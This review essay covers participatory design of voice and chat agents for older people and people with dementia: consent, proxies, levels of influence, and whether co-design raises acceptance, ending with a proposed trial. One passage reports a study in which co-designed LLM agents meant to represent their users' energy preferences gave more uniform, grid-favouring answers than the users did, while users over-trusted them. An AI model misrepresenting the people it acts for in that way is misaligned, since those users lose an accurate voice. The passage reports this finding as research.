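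*Views and Experiences of Dementia in People With Intellectual Disabilities* lists further methods from earlier research for people who have both conditions, including large print with pictograms, simpler wording, examples and, in one study, sign language. Researchers in three studies avoided the words "dementia" and "Alzheimer's" because participants didn't necessarily know their diagnosis. A researcher who begins a session by saying that the agent is for people with dementia could accidentally reveal a diagnosis.

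The wording of questions also matters. In *Listening before Asking* (Lai, Beaton and colleagues, 2026), an experienced carer warned that asking someone the colour of a pill amounts to testing their memory. Another carer said her relative might forget the beginning of a long question by the time it ended. Some preferred to ask indirectly, for example whether the person had used hot or cold water to wet the toothbrush, rather than whether they had brushed their teeth.

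The indirect question may be kinder, but it assumes that the person brushed their teeth. The same problem could arise in a design session, where "Would you like a bell or a chime?" is easy to answer but assumes that the person wants a reminder. Researchers who rely on simple choices therefore need to include an equally simple way to say no.

In *Older adults’ participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology*, Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues (2026) recommend several short meetings over a longer period, so that people with cognitive impairment don't get exhausted and have time to build trust. They also recommend simplified prototypes that don't depend on a single sense, and warn against relying too much on screens. *Identifying Facilitators and Obstacles in Piloting Dementia Initiatives*, a review of test sites for dementia products, adds that the same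 staff should run the sessions throughout.

It also recommends involving a relative or care professional. A familiar person can calm a participant and explain what an unclear answer probably means. But relatives may keep quiet about sensitive matters, as Breithaupt and colleagues found when they interviewed patients and informants together. The participant may also let the relative do the talking. Meeting them together and then separately would reduce both problems, although it takes longer.

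### Inside the MeBo design sessions

MeBo is a voice agent that talks with older people about their memories. Rahman and colleagues designed it with the help of eleven Americans aged 63 to 78. To prepare, the researchers read 38 papers on similar technology. They then met one-on-one with each person for 90 minutes over Microsoft Teams.

The session began with a memory prompted by an object, song or photograph. Participants then looked at four storyboards of a proposed device called Memory Box. One showed a first conversation by voice alone, another showed a returning user with photographs, a third showed music bringing back memories, and the fourth showed different generations making plans together. The drawings used muted colours and semi-abstract figures so that participants could imagine their own lives in them.

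Next came three exercises on a shared online board:

- **Memories and cues:** participants sorted cards naming subjects such as childhood and family, and cues such as songs and photographs.
- **Personality:** they chose adjectives and roles for the agent, and discussed what it shouldn't do.
- **Wish list:** they completed sentences beginning "I wish the Memory Box could", then ranked the results.

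The session ended with a discussion of privacy, control and how the device might fit into family life.

The researchers had planned Memory Box as a tool for prompting and storing memories, but participants in the sessions kept asking whether it would listen to them and remember earlier conversations. The researchers therefore redesigned it as MeBo, a companion with a choice of four personalities, including a calm companion and a historian. Participants also wanted control over what it remembered, so MeBo shows its memories on a screen where users can correct or delete them. Labels distinguish what the user said from what MeBo inferred.

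The researchers still made the final choice of features in their own meetings. One woman accepted the idea only "as long as it's not connected to an online AI". The version the researchers built uses a commercial language model from Google for conversation and keeps a backup in the cloud. A participant can therefore help shape an agent that she might refuse to use, though there may have been no practical way to meet this woman's condition.

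A 73-year-old man said, "I wouldn't want the device to engage me". Waiting for the user to speak first may be a good rule for a companion but not for a medication reminder. The Bielefeld participants accepted an agent that spoke first to deliver reminders.

Rahman and colleagues don't report any cognitive impairment among the eleven participants or mention a memory test. They recruited through university mailing lists, and eight participants had a college or graduate degree. Everyone also had to complete a long video call and work with virtual cards. The study therefore can't show whether the method works for people with MCI or dementia. Paper cards and shorter meetings might make the method suitable for some of them, and the researchers want to include people with a wider range of cognitive abilities in future.

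The team then tested a working version with 20 other older people. To imitate a year of use in one session, the researchers filled MeBo's memory with details about a fictional user called Alex and gave participants eight tasks from different points in the year. Participants rated MeBo's usability at 87.75 out of 100. Their intention to use it was weaker, at 3.92 out of 5, and seven of the 20 scored at or below the midpoint.

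The test also produced objections to choices that had come out of the design sessions. The designers had created four personalities because the eleven people in the first group had different tastes, but one woman in the test thought that too many choices could confuse older people and that they might need preset options. A group that small can suggest good ideas without representing all older people.

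### When carers stand in for users

In Bielefeld, carers took part in the focus groups in place of the impaired adults. The researchers asked these adults about their design wishes after they had used Billie, but the 2013 paper doesn't report the answers, and the researchers were still analysing much of the material about this group. The daily calendar was therefore the carers' idea, and the paper doesn't establish whether the users wanted it.

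A proxy is a person who answers on someone else's behalf. The Alzheimer's Society's *Carers, Proxies and the Triangle of Care* explains that dementia can limit people's ability to recall their feelings, which is one reason to ask a proxy. Carers also see patterns that would not show up in a single interview. For instance, carers told Lai and colleagues that reminders worked less well late in the day, when their relatives were more confused.

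But carers told Lai and colleagues that they often couldn't tell whether their relative had finished a task, and looked for signs such as a wet towel or a warm microwave. Written records don't always help. One caregiver had found that a paid care worker was writing almost the same notes from visit to visit. If researchers ask carers how often people forget their pills, some of the answers will be guesses.

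Carers and patients may also want different things, as they did over medication reminders in the survey by Korchut and colleagues. The Alzheimer's Society tells services to expect such differences and balance the interests of both groups.

Carers may also underestimate what people can do. A respondent with dementia in Dementia Alliance International's *Valuing the advocacy of people with dementia* (2021) described a "gross and systemic underestimation" of everyone with the condition, even in its later stages. This is one person's view, published by an organisation that campaigns for people with dementia. But a team that asks only carers can't find out when the carers are wrong. *Meaningful inclusion of people with dementia in interview research* describes systematic exclusion as epistemic injustice, which roughly means treating people unfairly as sources of knowledge.

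Carers can take part in design without replacing the user. In *Surfacing the Voices of People with Dementia*, Dai and Moffatt argue that relatives and professionals, if researchers involve them well, can help people with dementia make their views heard. For example, if a man says he wants no reminders and his wife says he needs six a day, the researchers could record both answers and try to find out why they differ. Merging the answers into one request from "the users" would hide a disagreement that the designers need to know about.

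Design groups can also be mixed. For *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, people with dementia joined two design sessions with family members, an occupational therapist and the care organisation's chief strategy officer. Participants in such groups may not have an equal say, particularly if some talk faster or manage the building where a person with dementia lives.

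### Consent, assent and capacity

Participants have to agree to take part before the design work can begin. Consent means that someone understands what the research involves and freely agrees to it. Capacity is the ability to make that decision, which requires understanding the information, weighing it up and communicating a choice. A person can have capacity for one decision but not another. Assent is a simpler agreement from someone who may be unable to give full consent.

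In *Co‐Design of a Community of Practice*, people with dementia judged for themselves whether they were able to participate, and could bring a carer. Self-assessment respects their judgement, but it may not work for people who are unaware of their difficulties.

In *Supporting the Well-Being of People Living With Dementia and Their Family Carers*, researchers discussed the project with each person and carer, then checked that the person with dementia could say in their own words what they were agreeing to, which is better evidence of understanding than a signature. A researcher was allowed to sign the form for someone who had understood and agreed, but nobody needed this.

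*Community places visited and abandoned by people living with dementia* recorded spoken assent from people who couldn't give written consent, and also obtained written consent from their care partners. It asked for consent again at each stage. A single form at the start isn't enough, because someone with dementia may agree to take part and forget the project days later.

*Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* describes a lighter consent procedure on a specialist dementia ward. The researchers thought written consent would be too burdensome, so an assistant asked patients for spoken assent and watched their faces and body language for signs of agreement or refusal. Posters informed the patients' families, and the researchers didn't record patients' names.

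This let researchers include people whom most studies leave out, but expressions are easy to misread. A patient may nod out of politeness or habit, so researchers have to make stopping easy and keep looking for signs that someone wants to stop.

Wizard-of-Oz sessions work only if participants believe, at least for a while, that the agent is operating without human help. Researchers can explain the deception afterwards, but someone with poor memory may forget the explanation and remember a machine that understood every word. They could then form an opinion of the real agent, and agree to have one at home, based on a false belief about what it can do.

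### Degrees of influence

Dharmansyah and colleagues distinguish three levels of participation. In tokenistic involvement, researchers consult older people, but there is no sign that the answers affect the design. In consultative involvement, participants' views inform the design team's decisions. In genuine co-design, older people share the authority to decide, and the researchers can show how participants influenced the final product.

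The team looked for studies published since 2015 in which people aged 60 or over took part in designing assistive technology that uses AI, including robots, smart homes and wearable devices as well as conversational agents. Their searches, last updated in June 2026, found 15 studies. They rated three as genuine co-design, nine as consultative and one as tokenistic. The other two fell between levels, and one of these was tokenistic in its early phases.

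Their table of the studies also shows when older people were involved:

| Stage of design | Studies with older participants (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Learning about people's lives and needs | 14 |
| Defining the problem | 6 |
| Thinking of solutions | 7 |
| Making a prototype | 4 |
| Testing | 8 |

Dharmansyah and colleagues found that older people's participation is concentrated at the start of design. They conclude that it is also concentrated in testing, but by their count only one more study involved older people in testing than in thinking of solutions. The clearest gap is in making prototypes, when a team turns general wishes into a particular voice, screen or reminder.

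The three studies rated as genuine co-design all concerned agents based on LLMs. Two were Swedish studies of companion robots and shared a first author. The third was an American study of a voice assistant in which older people took part at every stage. LLMs may make it easier to share design decisions with participants, because developers can change how an agent talks by rewriting its instructions, and participants can hear the result the same day. Three studies are too few to tell, especially since two come from overlapping teams.

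None of these three studies involved people with cognitive impairment. Three others did, and all were rated consultative. Dharmansyah and colleagues found that those studies raised questions about capacity and assent but rarely resolved them, and concluded that the most important gap in the research is the lack of active participation by cognitively impaired people, whom these products are most meant to help.

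Many of the 15 papers gave an incomplete account of how participants affected the final design, so a low rating may partly reflect poor reporting. A team could also overstate its participants' influence, since few researchers want to call their own work tokenistic.

The early Billie work is too old to be included in the review, but by these definitions it was consultative, because users influenced the reminders and the calendar while the researchers decided what to build. Kopp and colleagues describe the later version as designed "for, and together with" its users, but the care provider had chosen the task of organising the day. MeBo's participants seem to have had more influence, since they changed its purpose, but they didn't share in the final decisions either.

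Werner (2025), in *Designing for to Designing With*, sets a stricter standard, under which co-designers also help to choose the problem. This matters for acceptance because a person who thinks that loneliness is the problem may not want a calendar, however good its reminders are. (Werner is writing about care partners, so even this standard could leave out the person with dementia.)

More influence isn't always better for the individual. Sharing decisions takes many meetings, and some people would rather spend twenty minutes giving their opinion. A team can respect that choice, but it should then describe the work as consultation.

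### Advisers who help plan the research

Researchers usually decide what to ask before they meet any participants. Lai and colleagues propose bringing in people with relevant experience when those questions are being chosen. For a project on home monitoring and reminders for people with dementia, they paid two advisers who had each cared for a relative with the condition, and met them once a month for more than a year.

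The advisers suggested new interview questions and pointed out wording that might distress people. They also advised the interviewer to use the questions as a guide and follow up on whatever caregivers raised. Later, they influenced how the researchers described the project. The team called it a feasibility study and avoided claiming that the technology would reduce caregivers' workload.

The researchers then interviewed ten caregivers and one person with dementia, who raised many of the concerns that the advisers had predicted, such as the difficulty of checking whether someone had completed a task. Lai and colleagues call this "anticipatory validity". But the interviewer had already heard the advisers' concerns and may have listened for them or asked about them. The study also did not compare these interviews with ones prepared without advisers. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the possible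 influence but consider it acceptable in exchange for more sensitive interviews.

The advisers had limited power because they joined a project that was already about monitoring and didn't decide on the interview themes or the conclusions. Both were carers, so the proposal could repeat the Bielefeld problem at an earlier stage, with carers helping to decide what researchers ask about people with dementia. Lai and colleagues suggest that future projects include advisers who have dementia.

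IMPACT Collaboratory's *Engaging and Working Effectively with PLWD as Stakeholder Advisors and Research Partners* (2021) describes two research advisers with dementia who draw on their own experience and on what they have learned from many others with the condition. Researchers have to adapt how they work with them because of their symptoms. Both advisers already knew how research works, and one had been a physician and the medical director of a care facility. People without that background may need more support in the same role, and they are probably closer to the typical user of a pill reminder.

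## Whether taking part in design raises acceptance

Two of the six older people in the first Bielefeld focus group thought that an agent like Billie would help them personally. In the last focus group, after participants had talked to Billie, four thought so. Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues conclude that "the participatory design process itself helped to enhance the acceptance of the technology".

The evidence that taking part in design raises acceptance comes only from the older participants. The paper has no before-and-after count for the adults with intellectual disability, who were less reluctant than the older participants to use Billie.

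### Two more people out of six

The paper reports how many people said yes each time, but not who they were. The simplest possibility is that the same six people answered twice, two of them switched from no to yes, and nobody switched the other way.

An exact McNemar test suits yes-or-no answers from the same people on two occasions. The test excludes the four people whose answers didn't change. If each of the other two was equally likely to switch to yes or to no, both would switch in the same direction half the time by chance, so p = 0.5.

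Only four people had said no at the start, so this group could not have produced a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. Even if all four had changed their minds, p would have been 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six people to switch in the same direction and none in the other. The count is therefore too small to support the claim, but it isn't evidence against it.

The six older people who used Billie may not have been the same six who were in the first focus group. The paper gives the focus group's ages as 73 to 85 and the users' ages as 76 to 85. Unless one of these figures is wrong, at least one person dropped out and another joined. Replacing one sceptic with one enthusiast would account for half of the increase.

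More participants would have solved the statistical problem, but would not have shown what caused any change between the two counts. In that time, people had seen a demonstration, used the prototype, met the researchers several times and said what they would change. The study had no comparison group that had only used Billie, so nobody can tell which of these experiences mattered.

*The Shape of Agency* (2024) draws a similar conclusion about researchers. Three who had been reluctant to work with AI were much more open to it after a session helping to design a tool for analysing qualitative data. The paper describes the design process as an intervention, but it also says that people get used to an idea as they work on it, so the researchers might also have become more open to AI if they had only tried the tool for the same length of time.

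### Five explanations

Acceptance could rise during a design project for at least five reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The product gets better | People who had no part in the design also prefer it to a version designed without users |
| People get familiar with it | People who only try the agent, for the same length of time, become just as willing to use it |
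| People feel that it is partly theirs | Those who helped design the agent like it more than others who have used it for just as long |
| People want to please the researchers | Approval drops when a stranger asks, or when saying yes costs something |
| Willing people join and stay | The rise shrinks or disappears once the researchers count everyone who started |

The first explanation is hard to apply to the six people in Bielefeld, because they had no earlier version of Billie to compare with the later one. In the first discussion, they had only a fictional older person and their own idea of an agent to go on. In the last discussion, they could judge a prototype they had used, although a hidden person had controlled it and deliberately made it get some appointments wrong.

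Familiarity seems a more likely explanation, since most of the older interviewees had little idea of what an assistant could do. But familiarity doesn't always help. In the Paris Living Lab, people's acceptance was about the same after four weekly sessions with a robot. Politeness may have contributed too, because the Bielefeld participants gave their final opinions in a group discussion with a team they had got to know.

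Participatory design can raise acceptance among people who took no part only if it improves the product. Someone who buys a finished version of Billie gets the large lettering and pleasant chime that participants asked for, but not their pride in having suggested them, and has no researchers to please. Buyers can become familiar with Billie by using it at home, without a design workshop. If a sense of ownership explains the increase, participatory design raises acceptance only among the few people who can take part.

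### Letting students choose a robot's features

Reich-Stiebert, Eyssel and Hohnemann (2019), in *Involve the user! Changing attitudes toward robots by user participation*, tested the effect of user participation using a comparison group. They also worked in Bielefeld, but with university students and robots meant to help people learn.

In the procedure described in *Acceptance and Applicability of Educational Robots* (Reich-Stiebert, 2019), one group of students evaluated the design of NAO, a small humanoid robot common in education and research. The other two groups, one with a low degree of participation and one with a high degree, chose features for a robot of their own, including the shape of its head, its colours, whether it used speech or gestures, and how it recognised and showed emotions.

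People can come to like something just because they have seen it or thought about it for longer. To control for this, the researchers gave every group 30 questions with similar content and the same amount of time. The Billie study had no such control.

Participation led to more positive attitudes towards educational robots in general and less anxiety about them. It had no significant effect on whether students wanted to learn with such a robot or own one. Reich-Stiebert suggests that the experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect an effect on these intentions. Students also never saw a picture of the robot they had put together. Earlier work by Norton and colleagues, cited in the dissertation, found that people value something they made much more if they finish it.

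The experiment makes two of the five explanations less likely. Nobody received a robot, so a better robot is an unlikely cause, and the equal time makes familiarity unlikely too. A sense of ownership or a wish to give the researchers the answer they hoped for could explain the result.

The choice of comparison may also explain why the two groups differed in their attitudes to robots in general. The students who didn't participate had to judge an existing robot, which could have flaws such as an annoying voice, while the others could imagine the robot they liked best. A fairer comparison group would have rated a set of features that another student had chosen.

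Even if participation caused the improvement, the result would support only a modest version of the Bielefeld claim. The students' attitudes changed, and whether Billie would be helpful is also a question about attitude. A change in attitude doesn't show that two more people would have taken Billie home. Picking a robot's head shape from a list is also very little participation, so a longer project with older people could have a larger effect or none.

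### A chatbot for a retirement community

Two recent projects used LLM chatbots and older participants, which makes them closer to today's health agents. Neither had a comparison group.

The first study concerns a retirement community in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, where residents have to use an online portal to find out about meals and events. *User-Centered LLM Chatbot to Bridge Information Gaps in Retirement Community* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews, observation sessions and sketching workshops with older people. These led to a chatbot with large print, high contrast, voice input and example questions that residents could select with one tap. After using it briefly, participants said they felt more confident about looking for technology tips or health information.

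Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Cognitive Gap*, then tested a newer version in a 90-minute workshop for 35 residents. The workshop began with 30 minutes on what language models can and can't do, followed by a 15-minute demonstration. Residents spent the last 45 minutes using the chatbot for tasks such as finding a recipe or checking the schedule. They filled in surveys before and after the workshop.

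On a five-point scale, residents' understanding of why the chatbot gave certain answers rose by 0.93 points, and their confidence in using AI by 0.63. Both increases were statistically significant. General trust in AI rose less, and not significantly (p = 0.11). Chen and colleagues think residents may have become more discerning as they learned how the system worked, which would be a good outcome. Some residents did ask to see the chatbot's sources. Alternatively, trust may have risen but the study was too small to detect it.

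Only 25 of the 35 residents completed the surveys, and some results come from even fewer people. The average rise of 0.93 in understanding can't come from 25 people giving whole-number answers, because their average change would be a multiple of 0.04. With 25 people or fewer, 0.93 is possible only if 14 or 15 of them answered the question both times. If the other residents' understanding didn't change, the average rise among all 35 would be about 0.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the missing residents may also have been the most uncomfortable with AI.

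The researchers call the session a "Co-Design and Literacy Workshop", but most of it was teaching and practice. They had consulted two board members and three residents about the chatbot beforehand, and they planned to use the attendees' feedback for the next version. The changes in the survey responses are therefore better evidence for the effects of teaching than of taking part in design.

The workshop also provides a rough test of the product. Residents had helped to shape the chatbot's features over several rounds, yet workshop participants rated its usability at 60.5 out of 100, below the usual average of 68. Older residents gave lower ratings, and some of them struggled with scrolling and double-clicking. One person still thought it an improvement on the portal: "The current platform is terrible, this is better." A design process may produce something that is better than the existing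 portal but still awkward for a person of 85.

(The residents mostly wanted the chatbot for practical matters such as events and repairs, and were wary of using it for medical or financial questions. Their acceptance of it says little about whether they would accept a medication agent.)

### Four people and an exercise coach

For *Creating Opportunities*, Choudhry, Mazumder and colleagues (2025) worked with four Americans aged 60 to 70 on an app with an LLM exercise coach. Each spent about 90 to 120 minutes on Zoom, looking at a mock-up of the app and asking the coach questions on behalf of Charlie, an invented person with his own health goals and step count.

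The sessions produced useful corrections. One person couldn't tell which coloured ring stood for which exercise goal. Participants wanted to add health conditions gradually instead of filling in a long form at the start, and they disliked typing long messages on a phone. They also noticed that a table that looks neat on the screen is hard to follow when the coach reads it aloud, a problem that a designer working alone might easily miss.

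These changes could make the app better for other people, but the study can't show whether taking part made the four participants keener on it, because Choudhry and colleagues didn't measure acceptance before and after the sessions. The participants also had hardly any reluctance to begin with. All four were university-educated and comfortable with technology, had taken part in an earlier interview study, and had already expressed interest in both the co-design work and the future app.

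### What a review of 40 studies found

Fischer, Peine and Östlund (2019), in *The Importance of User Involvement*, reviewed 40 studies from 2014 to 2018 in which people aged 50 or over contributed to the design of technology, from mobile apps to robots. Ten of the studies cited greater acceptance as a reason for involving older people, and six cited adoption (people taking up the product).

The review found good evidence that designers learned about older people's lives and changed their prototypes as a result. Older participants often enjoyed being involved and liked seeing their ideas in the design. In one project, they were disappointed to hear that the neighbourhood platform they had worked on would not be built, apparently because they had forgotten it was only an example. Such disappointment suggests that participants do feel ownership of what they help design, whatever effect that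 has on later use.

The evidence on acceptance was mixed. In one study, 90 per cent of older people and 89 per cent of younger people preferred tools redesigned with older people's help to existing ones. If the younger people had no part in the redesign, a sense of ownership can't explain their preference, so this is some of the better evidence that the redesign improved the tools. In another study, 73 per cent of people saw no added value in a community platform they had helped to develop. Mobility aids that older people had helped create also got low ratings, from both users and non-users of similar aids.

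The evidence on adoption was weaker, because most studies didn't measure it. Studies that reported success relied on questionnaires and prototype tests, not on how many people took up the finished product. One project in the review involved older people, but its product never reached the market. The project had consulted people living in their own homes, while the eventual customers lived in care homes, and the team had neglected feedback about usability and price.

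Fischer and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how involving older people in design affects acceptance and adoption. They note that other reviews, not limited to older people, have found a positive link between user involvement and a system's success. The findings may differ partly because design researchers often finish their work before the product goes on sale.

In 28 of the review's 40 studies, older people had little influence, for example because they only answered questionnaires or tested prototypes, so a weak effect might reflect how little they participated. The researchers also left out studies that focused solely on cognitive impairment, so the review's conclusions may not apply to people with dementia.

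### Whether people who took no part benefit

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a health agent designed with users or one designed without them and then compared acceptance. A few studies come close to addressing parts of this question.

One study in the review by Fischer and colleagues followed a 24-hour design contest in which young engineers worked with older people to different degrees. An independent jury placed the two teams that had worked most closely with older people far ahead of the rest. The jury's independence strengthens this result, because its members had no stake in the designs and no reason to please the researchers. But two teams is a very small sample, and their engineers may also have been the most skilled. A jury's opinion of an app is also only indirect evidence of whether people would keep it.

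In *Designing Multi-Modal Conversational Agents for the Kitchen with Older Adults* (Kuoppamäki, Jaberibraheem and colleagues, 2023), eight older people at a workshop wrote conversations they would like to have with a cooking assistant, and the researchers acted some of them out. Ten older people then followed a recipe with help from the resulting agent, while a hidden researcher chose its replies. They still had trouble hearing it, correcting it, and getting it to confirm or repeat things. The agent might have been worse without the workshop, but the study didn't test a version designed without one.

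The test of MeBo, the companion that talks about memories, was also limited because the twenty older participants had only one version to judge. They were suitable testers, though, because they had not helped to design it.

*Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (2024) tested whether on-screen characters work better when they mention that their designer resembles the user in background. Computer science students had co-designed the characters, which encouraged other computer science students to keep a gratitude journal. The researchers expected the mention to help, but it made no significant difference to students' intentions to keep a journal (p = 0.59). The study measured those intentions rather than acceptance of the character, and the result may not hold for older people. Still, it gives no support to the idea that a company could pass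 some of the sense of ownership on to its customers by advertising an agent as "designed by people your age".

### When helping to design an agent makes people trust it too much

If taking part in design raises acceptance by giving people a sense of ownership, the higher acceptance may not be good for them, because they could become fond of an agent that serves them badly.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped twelve British adults create agents to answer questions about household energy on their behalf. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own in a few situations, and revised the description when the answers differed. Afterwards, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

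Fell then gave the people and their agents a new set of situations. The agents matched some people well and others poorly. Their answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. One proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and an agent gave opposite answers on this, the agent's answer was the one in favour. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents' answers mentioned the benefits for the electricity grid.

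Participants hadn't seen these results when they judged their agents. They had seen a few tests, most of which ended well because they could keep correcting the agent until it agreed with them. Sometimes a participant instead decided the agent's answer was better than their own. Fell calls the combination an "overtrust engine" and thinks pride in one's own work and the wish to look good both contribute.

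The study has no comparison group either, so it can't show that people would have trusted the agents less if someone else had made them. People's opinions about unfamiliar energy schemes also change from day to day, which would make even a good agent look inaccurate. Still, a health agent could easily cause the same problem. If Ruth helps to design a medication reminder and watches it handle her three usual tablets correctly, she may trust it with a new prescription that nobody has tested, even though her greater trust doesn't make the agent any safer.

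### Participation as something users are owed

Many researchers would argue that people who will live with an agent should have a say in what it does, whether or not this makes them happier with the result. Fischer and colleagues trace participatory design to ideals of empowerment and democracy, and eight of the studies they reviewed gave empowerment as a purpose. On this view, a trial that found no effect on acceptance wouldn't be a reason to stop involving users in design.

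The argument that participants deserve a say in design seems right as far as it goes, and it is especially strong for people with cognitive impairment, because other people already make so many decisions for them. But it also means that rejecting the agent is a perfectly good answer from a participant, even though it would be a failure if the workshops were meant to raise acceptance. The team should be prepared to change the agent or drop it in response.

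A participatory design process can also raise acceptance without giving people any real say. One study in the review, of robots in care homes, found that designers could consistently ignore residents' concerns even while involving them. If those residents had come to like the robot more anyway, the workshops would have promoted it without addressing their concerns.

The argument from fairness doesn't establish how much participation is enough, or who should take part. In 26 of the 40 studies, researchers recruited older people through local networks such as senior centres. Six residents of one retirement home, for example, can't consent on behalf of everyone who will later hear an agent's reminders. The argument also doesn't show whether people are likely to use the agent, which a care provider needs to know when deciding how many to buy.

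### A study that would answer the causal question

Such a study would need two parts, one testing whether participatory design improves the agent and one testing whether it makes participants more willing to use it, because either effect can occur without the other.

The first part would test the product. Several teams would each make two versions of a medication reminder, with the same functions, language model, budget and deadline. Older people would share the design decisions for one version, while the team would rely on published guidelines and expert advice for the other. People who had worked on neither version would then get one of them at random and keep it for six months. With only one team, any difference between the versions could be due to one having a more talented designer.

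The second part would test the experience of participating. Everyone would end up with the same finished agent, but a random draw would decide what they did beforehand:

| Group | Before the agent arrives at home |
|---|---|
| Design | Helps to decide what the agent does, in six sessions |
| Practice | Tries the same prototypes in six sessions with the same staff, but has no say in the design |
| Introduction | Gets an ordinary explanation of how to use the finished agent |

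If the practice group accepted the agent more than the introduction group did, the likely cause would be familiarity, perhaps along with the friendliness of the staff. If the design group accepted it more than the practice group did, the likely cause would be having a say in the design.

Taking part in design might raise acceptance because people have real influence, or only because they feel they do. *Investigating User Perceptions of Collaborative Agenda Setting in Virtual Health Counseling Session* (2024) describes an experiment that offers a way to separate the two, with healthy women aged 18 to 45. One group agreed with a health agent on the topics of the conversation. In a second group, the agent asked for preferences, ignored them, and presented a fixed list that it said was based on the person's interests. A third group got the fixed list without being asked anything. Researchers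 could use the same three conditions for design choices, although the deception would be harder to justify with people who might forget a later explanation of it.

To reduce polite answers, interviewers from another organisation would ask the questions without knowing who had been in which group. At the end, participants could choose between keeping the agent and receiving a modest sum of money, so anyone who kept it out of politeness would give up the money. The researchers would also count everyone who entered the draw, including people who gave up after the first session. Otherwise, a tiring design process could seem to raise acceptance only because it drove sceptics away.

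The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who accept the agent in each group, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. If participation raised acceptance from a third to two thirds, as the Bielefeld count suggests, each group would need about 32 people. For a rise from 50 to 65 per cent, which is probably more realistic, each group would need about 170.

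It would be hard to give 170 people a real say in a single agent. With an LLM, each person in the design group could help write the instructions for their own agent, and a partner in the practice group would receive an exact copy. The designers might prefer their own agents partly because the agents suited their tastes, so some designers would have to receive another designer's version to check for this.

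People with dementia would need a separate trial, with shorter sessions and more help. Someone who forgets choosing the chime may not feel proud of it six months later, so a sense of ownership might do little to keep them using the agent. The chime could still work if it was a good choice.
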